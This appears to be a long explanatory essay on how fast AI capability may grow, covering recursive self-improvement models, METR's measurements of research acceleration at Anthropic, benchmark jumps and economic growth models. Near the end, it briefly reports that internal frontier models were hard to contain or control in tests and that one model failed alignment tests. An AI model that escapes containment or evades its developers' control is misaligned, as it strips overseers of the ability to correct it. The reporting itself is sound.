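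The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally good AI with less computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to train an AI as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700. Efficiency and the computing power used for training together determine how capable the finished AI is. Human researchers and existing AI systems then look for further gains in efficiency, and the cycle begins again.

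The strength of each link in the cycle is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3. The model has three that matter most, and in each of them "discovery" means the amount by which algorithmic efficiency rises in a year:

- *s* is the response of discovery to the level of efficiency already reached. Past discoveries may provide tools for new ones, or may have used up the easy ideas.
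- *r* is the response of discovery to AI capability.
- *c* is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

The self-feedback loop runs from efficiency straight back to discovery, and its strength is *s*. The core loop runs from efficiency to capability and then to discovery, so its strength is *r* × *c*. With human labour and computing power fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates if

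*s* + *r* × *c* > 1

The threshold is one because growth is proportional. When efficiency is 1% higher, the yearly gain must also be 1% higher to keep the growth rate the same. Growth slows if the gain rises by less and speeds up if it rises by more. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* is well below one, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms have found that the condition fails there too without the core loop.

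Suppose *s* and *c* are both 0.5. If *r* is 0.8, the total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and progress fizzles out, meaning its growth rate keeps falling. If *r* is 1.1, the total is 0.5 + 1.1 × 0.5 = 1.05, and progress accelerates. The rise from 0.8 to 1.1 could be smooth, with AI becoming a little more helpful to researchers every month, but progress would still switch from fizzling out to accelerating as *r* passed 1.0.

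If the total were close to 1, it would be hard to tell at the time whether it was above or below. Suppose efficiency first doubles in four months. The eleventh doubling then takes eight months with a total of 0.9, and a little under three with a total of 1.05. With a total of 1.5, the doublings take 4 months, 2.8 months, 2 months and so on, and mathematically, infinitely many of them fit into the first 14 months. With a total of 1.05, infinitely many doublings take almost ten years.

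No real quantity becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before that point. Nobody knows when those frictions would start to slow AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the elasticities will probably change over time, so an acceleration may be temporary. The arithmetic still helps explain the older debate, because a total far above one gives something like Good's explosion, while a total close to one leaves time for Christiano's slightly worse systems to affect the world.

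### How close AI research is to the threshold

To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a requirement that three numbers multiply to more than 1. One of these numbers is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so the estimated return is about 1.

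Another factor is how much capability rises as efficiency improves. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double the research effort, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

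There is almost no direct evidence about the remaining number, which is how much research productivity rises with each point. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The best Claude models gained 16 points between then and Opus 4.8. At the start, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, short of the 15% needed.

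Both figures could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because survey respondents judged their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% a point. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, above the threshold.

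The threshold itself depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, but they also cite one of tenfold, and Genewein and colleagues cite one of sixfold. If research effort still triples each year, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | about 15% |
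| 6-fold | about 9% |
| 10-fold | about 7% |

Under the fastest of these estimates, the 9% would already meet the threshold. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore only weak evidence that AI research was not yet accelerating itself.

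METR examined Anthropic more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

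Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors only that it might be about to meet this threshold.

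Progress can speed up with a total below one if staff and computing power keep growing and AI makes each of them more productive, so a doubled pace does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself. It would do so only if it continued after those inputs stopped growing. But a doubling does suggest that *r* has been rising, and the September calibration, which averages over more than a year, may already be out of date.

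### What could hold the loop back

As AI takes over the parts of research it does well, the parts it does badly increasingly limit how fast research can go. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train an AI, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing by 45%, but even making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total by less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the other part.

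Computing power for experiments is one likely bottleneck. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and the rest went on the final training runs of its products. Automated researchers could produce many more ideas, but they would still have to wait for chips to test them. However, better researchers may need fewer experiments because they choose them well. Economists' estimates of how far extra research labour can replace computing power are inconclusive.

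A shortage of computing power for training could be more serious. Many recent algorithmic gains help large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop improving capability until companies had built enough chips to use them. AI cannot speed up building chip factories the way it speeds up coding. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips ran short, they would have reason to look for algorithms that do more with the same hardware.

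Chips also depend on politics and money. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to a larger version of their model. In that version, the loops could push the total above one even if the research loop alone was too weak, though the researchers expect the economic loops to work more slowly because building takes time.

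Data may run short too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text this decade, and repeatedly training an AI on its own unfiltered output can make the AI worse. But AI can produce useful data by using computing power to work on a problem and keeping the good answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way by learning from games against itself, without any change to its basic design. The method works best where a machine can tell good answers from bad ones, as in a game with fixed rules. Nobody has a reliable way to score the answers of an AI with general intelligence beyond the human level, and Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might stall for this reason.

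Human judgement is the bottleneck that AI researchers mention most. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said in Patel's (2026) podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* that a model can write far more code than a person without making its user 100 times as productive. The weakest skills, such as judgement and the ability to check one's own work, still limit the rest. He also said that each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after about a month.

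Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, expects "lossy self-improvement" instead of an explosion. He thinks AI could soon make designing and testing experiments ten times faster, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. In his view, much of science consists of colleagues understanding one another's results, and people will not get much faster at that. He also expects extra agents working in parallel to add less and less.

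There is some evidence for his last point. METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human experts cost roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agents quickly found cheap gains, but stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is also sceptical that running many agents at once will lead to dramatic gains.

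The evidence on judgement is less favourable to Lambert. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. If that trend continues, judgement may not remain a human bottleneck for long, although choosing well between options is easier than thinking of a new one. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Many of these bottlenecks may be real but too far off to prevent several years of very fast progress.

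### Fast in the laboratory, slower outside

The core loop depends on AI that is good at AI research, which is a narrower ability than being useful across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces goods and services. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate includes only narrow capability. Progress in laboratories could therefore enter a self-sustaining acceleration while broad capability, and economic growth with it, continued at roughly the old pace.

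A narrow acceleration, confined to some fields, is plausible because AI improves fastest at tasks with answers that a machine can check. Mathematics, much of programming and much AI research involve such tasks, but managing a team or looking after a patient does not. An AI researcher, for example, can measure whether a change to an algorithm made training cheaper. AI might therefore solve famous mathematical problems and discover new materials while most people's jobs changed slowly.

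Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, wrote an essay on AI self-improvement, and one reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the sort. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts most of the reader's premise. He says AI systems are worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He thinks AI research will nevertheless accelerate because it has so many measurable goals, and that a single year might then bring as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting systems would be better at nearly everything, including video editing.

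This depends on narrow progress spreading to other areas. Patel gives some good precedents. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models became useful in many other fields. Such cases are easier to find in hindsight than to predict. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said on Patel's podcast that AI might instead become superb at everything people turn into a benchmark or training exercise and still fall short in real use. He thought this unlikely, because training on particular tasks already produces some general improvement.

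Cindy Wu, another of Patel's critics, objected that improving a score is easy compared with turning a vague aim such as good judgement into a score that an AI cannot cheat, which takes carefully chosen data. Patel answered that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and artificial text. AI researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI could plausibly take it over.

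This answers Wu's point about data better than her point about measurement. Predicting text and playing games are broad tests, but a system could do very well at both and still manage people badly. Cunningham and colleagues also suspect that better filtering is a one-time gain. But they think a narrow acceleration could become a broad one if an AI optimising for benchmarks discovered, say, how to learn a new job from a few examples. The slow change outside the laboratories would then end quickly, and people who had judged the pace of AI by their own workplaces would have had little warning.

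Even a narrow acceleration could affect who holds power, though personal life and employment might look normal throughout. A company with a small lead in skill might gain a large lead in capability before its rivals or its government could respond. Developers would also have less time to test each system before the next one arrived.

Richard Ngo, whom Lambert quotes with approval, expects people who predict an imminent explosion to be "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". Ngo does not think superintelligence will arrive within eight years, but he expects things to move so fast that it will feel as if those people were right. Lambert says fundamental breakthroughs that depended on imagination would change his mind, and he allows that the laboratories may already have made some in private.

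### Routes that do not need self-improvement

Superintelligence might also arrive without a strong feedback loop. The DeepMind Institute essay *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists recursive self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new technical approaches and better coordination between AI agents. Progress on one route can speed up the others.

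Scaling means continuing to add computing power and data. It is the easiest route to forecast, because researchers can extrapolate from past trends, but how much capability each increase will add is uncertain. If Altman's logarithmic rule holds, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute produces only steady progress, but if capability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues also point out that scale could be enough even if no single AI became smarter than a person, because millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a human brain, would together be very different from one.

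A sudden jump would most likely come from a new technical approach. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, told Patel that much depends on how far today's training methods fall short of the best learning algorithm a chip could run. If the gap is large, someone may find a much better method that existing data centres can run immediately. Hardly anyone can predict when that will happen, and Christiano allowed for this kind of exception.

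Coordination might be more gradual. Companies and research institutes already solve problems that no individual could, and groups of AI agents might do the same with fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. But human organisations benefit from people with different skills, and it is unclear whether thousands of copies of the same model would gain as much from working together. This kind of collective superintelligence could also emerge without anybody deciding to build it, as firms connected their AI agents to one another in the ordinary course of business.

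AI could bring large changes even if the best systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result cognitive industrialisation, because intellectual work of today's AI standard would become a cheap commodity, as cloth did when machines began to weave it. In 2026, AI rewrote a 500,000-line program in a different programming language in under two weeks. If the price kept falling at this rate, almost anyone could eventually order similar work for a few dollars.

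## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth or sudden

Since 2019, broad measures of AI capability have risen fairly steadily, without long pauses or enormous leaps. The rise has become steeper, probably twice, and on some individual tests AI has gone from answering almost no questions correctly to answering most of them correctly within a year. The same underlying progress can produce all of these patterns, so whether it looks smooth or sudden depends heavily on how each measurement works.

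### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts searched the records of ships, bridges, explosives and many other technologies for sudden jumps in progress. It found ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain jumps. At the earlier rate of progress, explosives would have taken thousands of years to release as much energy per kilogram as the first nuclear weapons did. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, so whether an invention counts as a sudden jump may depend on what is measured.

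The true rate of jumps is probably even lower than these numbers, because AI Impacts looked hardest at cases that people had proposed as likely discontinuities. Judging by this record, AI is unlikely to jump ahead by a century's worth of progress at once. But none of the technologies in the survey could do research, which weakens the argument.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

In 2022, language models seemed to regularly make sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, lists tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while much larger ones did well, such as arithmetic with long numbers. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the large models' success.

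Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of these jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
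|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only when every digit of a long answer is right, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per digit appears to have learned almost nothing, while one that improves from 90% to 99% appears to have made a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit, most of the sudden jumps became steady improvement.

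However, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss, the prediction error that perplexity also expresses, falls below a certain value. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, so some thresholds seem to be real. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate. An accountant has little use for a total with nine of its ten digits correct, and would reasonably say that the software suddenly started to work once it got all ten right.

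### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizons, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, use tasks of many lengths, so they are less likely to jump than a score on one kind of problem. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

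An agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that people finish in two hours. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR pays also know little about the project beforehand, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's.

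In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 197 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, and at the second, about 6.9-fold. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that AI progress that year had been about 50% faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jumps. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August, because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score, and several had trained models much larger than GPT-4.

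Task length is a somewhat uneven measure of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range at around the time the trend seemed to steepen, so some of the steepening may have come from how progress was measured.

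By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

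Ramez Naam thinks METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he extends METR's measure to the best models of September 2026 and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's estimate from its own research work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the 26.7-hour figure is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

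The size of this gap is uncertain, because 26.7 hours is well beyond the range where METR trusts its older tasks, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The smooth exponential therefore describes neat tasks with clear answers, and its slope may not apply to ordinary office work.

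### Two changes of slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that also lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The method jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so a new model needs to take only some of the tests. When models master one benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale.

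Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, found that the best score on it rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration began at about the time companies started releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. For those three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

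The second change came from METR's study of Anthropic, which used the company's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to that month, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes other companies' models. It suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

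If both changes of slope are real, the growth rate nearly doubled in 2024 and then rose by a further factor of 1.4 to 1.9, which would make it now roughly 2.7 to 3.6 times as high as in early 2024.

Even so, this is a small discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend, far short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts considers rare. It still surprised people who had modelled this process. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's findings imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

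The data are also consistent with a sudden jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in slope, but he thinks that reading is untenable once the company's internal models are included. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. The chart has too few models to distinguish firmly between a jump and a change in slope.

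### Thousands of workplace tasks

Most of these measures rely on problems that a computer can mark. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead surveyed people who do the work. It examined whether AI takes over work in narrow surges or improves at everything together.

In a "crashing wave", AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. A small improvement then takes tasks of a certain length from almost certain failure to almost certain success, which is an unwelcome surprise for the people who do them. In a "rising tide", the success rate falls gently with length, so each improvement makes AI a little better at short and long tasks alike.

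The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks and kept those on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these into specific assignments. The published results cover 12,078 assignments based on 6,648 tasks, with answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation each graded five answers, without knowing that AI had written them. They gave more than 60,000 grades on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or above meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

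Across all the models, 60% of answers were at least good enough to use, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success ranged from about 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the written part of the job.

The results looked like a rising tide, with gradual improvement across tasks of different lengths. When models had a 60% success rate on a task, they had a success rate of about 53% on one ten times as long. The slope in METR's original data is four times as steep, so the same increase in length would reduce 60% to about 34%. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models outperformed smaller ones of the same age mainly on short tasks.

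The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At this pace the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This doubling time is much shorter than METR's because in the study's data success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in success corresponds to a large gain in length. If success fell as steeply with length as in METR's data, the same yearly improvement would double the length only about every 11 months. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

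If the trend continues, they expect AI to produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow, and conclude that governments have several years to prepare.

The assignments were simpler than real work in important ways. Each came with all the information needed, and the models could not open files, ask questions or revise a draft after a colleague's comments. Answers were limited to 700 words. These simplifications may explain some of the flatness, since the steps the study left out are often why a job takes a person two days. The researchers tested other explanations, including errors in the workers' estimates of task length. Such errors could flatten the curve, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole difference from METR.

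The newest model in the study also came out two months before the second change of slope. A flat curve means that AI improves at many tasks together, at whatever speed. At the pace in the study, going from 70% to 90% success would take nearly four years. At twice that pace it would take less than two, and governments would lose much of their time to prepare. Nobody has yet shown whether the acceleration at Anthropic extends to this kind of work.

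### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

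Steady progress can produce a climb like this. METR and the MIT researchers both describe a model's chance of success with an S-shaped curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *x* measures how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the task. When they are equal, *x* is 0 and the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that a model scores exactly 1% in March, which makes *x* about −4.6, and that *x* then rises by the same 0.68 every month:

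| Months after March 2026 | *x* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −7.3 | 0.1% |
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 2 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 4 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 6 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 70% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 12 | 3.6 | 97% |

The score rises by one point in the first four months of the table and by 57 points between July and November, although ability rises by the same amount in both periods. Someone who saw only the first few scores would think the models were not improving.

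The table shows that steady progress could explain the jump, but a curve with two adjustable numbers will pass through any two scores. The curve is also very steep. On ARC-AGI-3, *x* rose more than 20 times as fast as in the MIT study, where it rose by about 0.36 a year. One likely reason is that the puzzles in a single test tend to resemble one another, so a model that learns to solve some of them can soon solve most. The MIT tasks came from hundreds of occupations and had much less in common. Developers also pay attention to famous benchmarks. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release.

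The same model's two November scores differ by 30 points because the setup around it changed, so a jump on one benchmark may partly reflect better tools and instructions. But OpenAI's adaptations cannot fully explain the rise in scores, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

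Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have usually been too high. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms are the part of progress that AI can most easily speed up.

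Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal to pace development by perplexity. His main objection is that a model's pretraining loss says nothing about what it learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects some of his examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
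| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. That gap equals about a year's progress at the rate before October 2025, roughly 15 points a year, and Pachocki's measure does not capture it. GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored below both reasoning models. A limit on loss could therefore push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. He wants to combine several measures, including how much AI is speeding up AI research.

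AI has become good at some of that research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by 24 recruited human experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

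Such efficiency would ease a shortage of computing power for experiments. The result is harder to reconcile with METR's finding that models could not design a useful test. Choosing experiments to reach a set goal may be easier for models than deciding what is worth measuring. Eight tasks are also a small sample of what researchers do.

Cotra has estimated how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. The figure rises further because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's rough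 guess is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold with the company's internal models. This agrees with Cotra's estimate, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the figure is self-reported and the estimate depends on several rough assumptions.

### What the public sees

The public sees only the models that AI companies release. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both firms have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones internal.

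Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, so customers got the improvements from both models in one release rather than two.

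A short delay in releasing a model hides little progress from the public. If task horizons double every 131 days, they grow by about 25% during a six-week delay. In METR's data from Anthropic, dprkay found two internal models that differed from public models of the same date by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress. A year's delay would hide a nearly sevenfold gain and defeat the purpose of iterative deployment.

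The public also learns late about changes in the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic agrees that the public needs more information. It has begun to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power, and it plans to let outside evaluators check the figures.

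## Economic models of work, wages and growth

Measurements of AI's abilities do not show what will happen to paid work, which most adults depend on. If AI can do nine-tenths of a job, the person who does the rest might become more valuable, until AI can do that part too. Economists have built models to work out when automation would make workers more valuable and when it would make them less so. In several of these models, gradual automation raises wages for years and then lowers them, while output keeps growing.

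### Why a few human tasks can hold back growth

Most of these models are task-based. They treat economic output as the result of many tasks, and automation as machines taking over tasks from people. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this approach to AI in 2017. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which builds on their work, reports that they found bottlenecks may limit growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

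Suppose that tasks are strict complements, which means that every unit of output needs all of them in fixed proportions, as every car needs one engine and four wheels. Machines then take over half of the work at no cost. The workers who used to do that half move to the other half, which now has twice as many people, so output doubles. If a share *s* of the work becomes free, output can rise to at most

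1 / (1 − *s*)

times its old level. The limit is twofold when half the work is free, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. At 100% there is no limit, because no human task is left to hold the others back.

This makes steady automation look slow at first and explosive at the end. If machines take over 5% of the original tasks every year, the limit on output rises like this:

| Year | Work automated | Highest possible output (start = 1) | Rise over the next year |
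|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 11% |
| 15 | 75% | 4 | 25% |
| 18 | 90% | 10 | 100% |
| 19 | 95% | 20 | no limit |

If output kept up with this limit, the path would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Actual output would lag the limit, since machines cost money and workers take time to change jobs.

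In practice, more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for strict complements. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of a single task are enough to make output unlimited, so there are no true bottlenecks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a general formula in which the limit is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). If σ is 0.5, automating half the work could raise output fourfold, instead of twofold as with strict complements.

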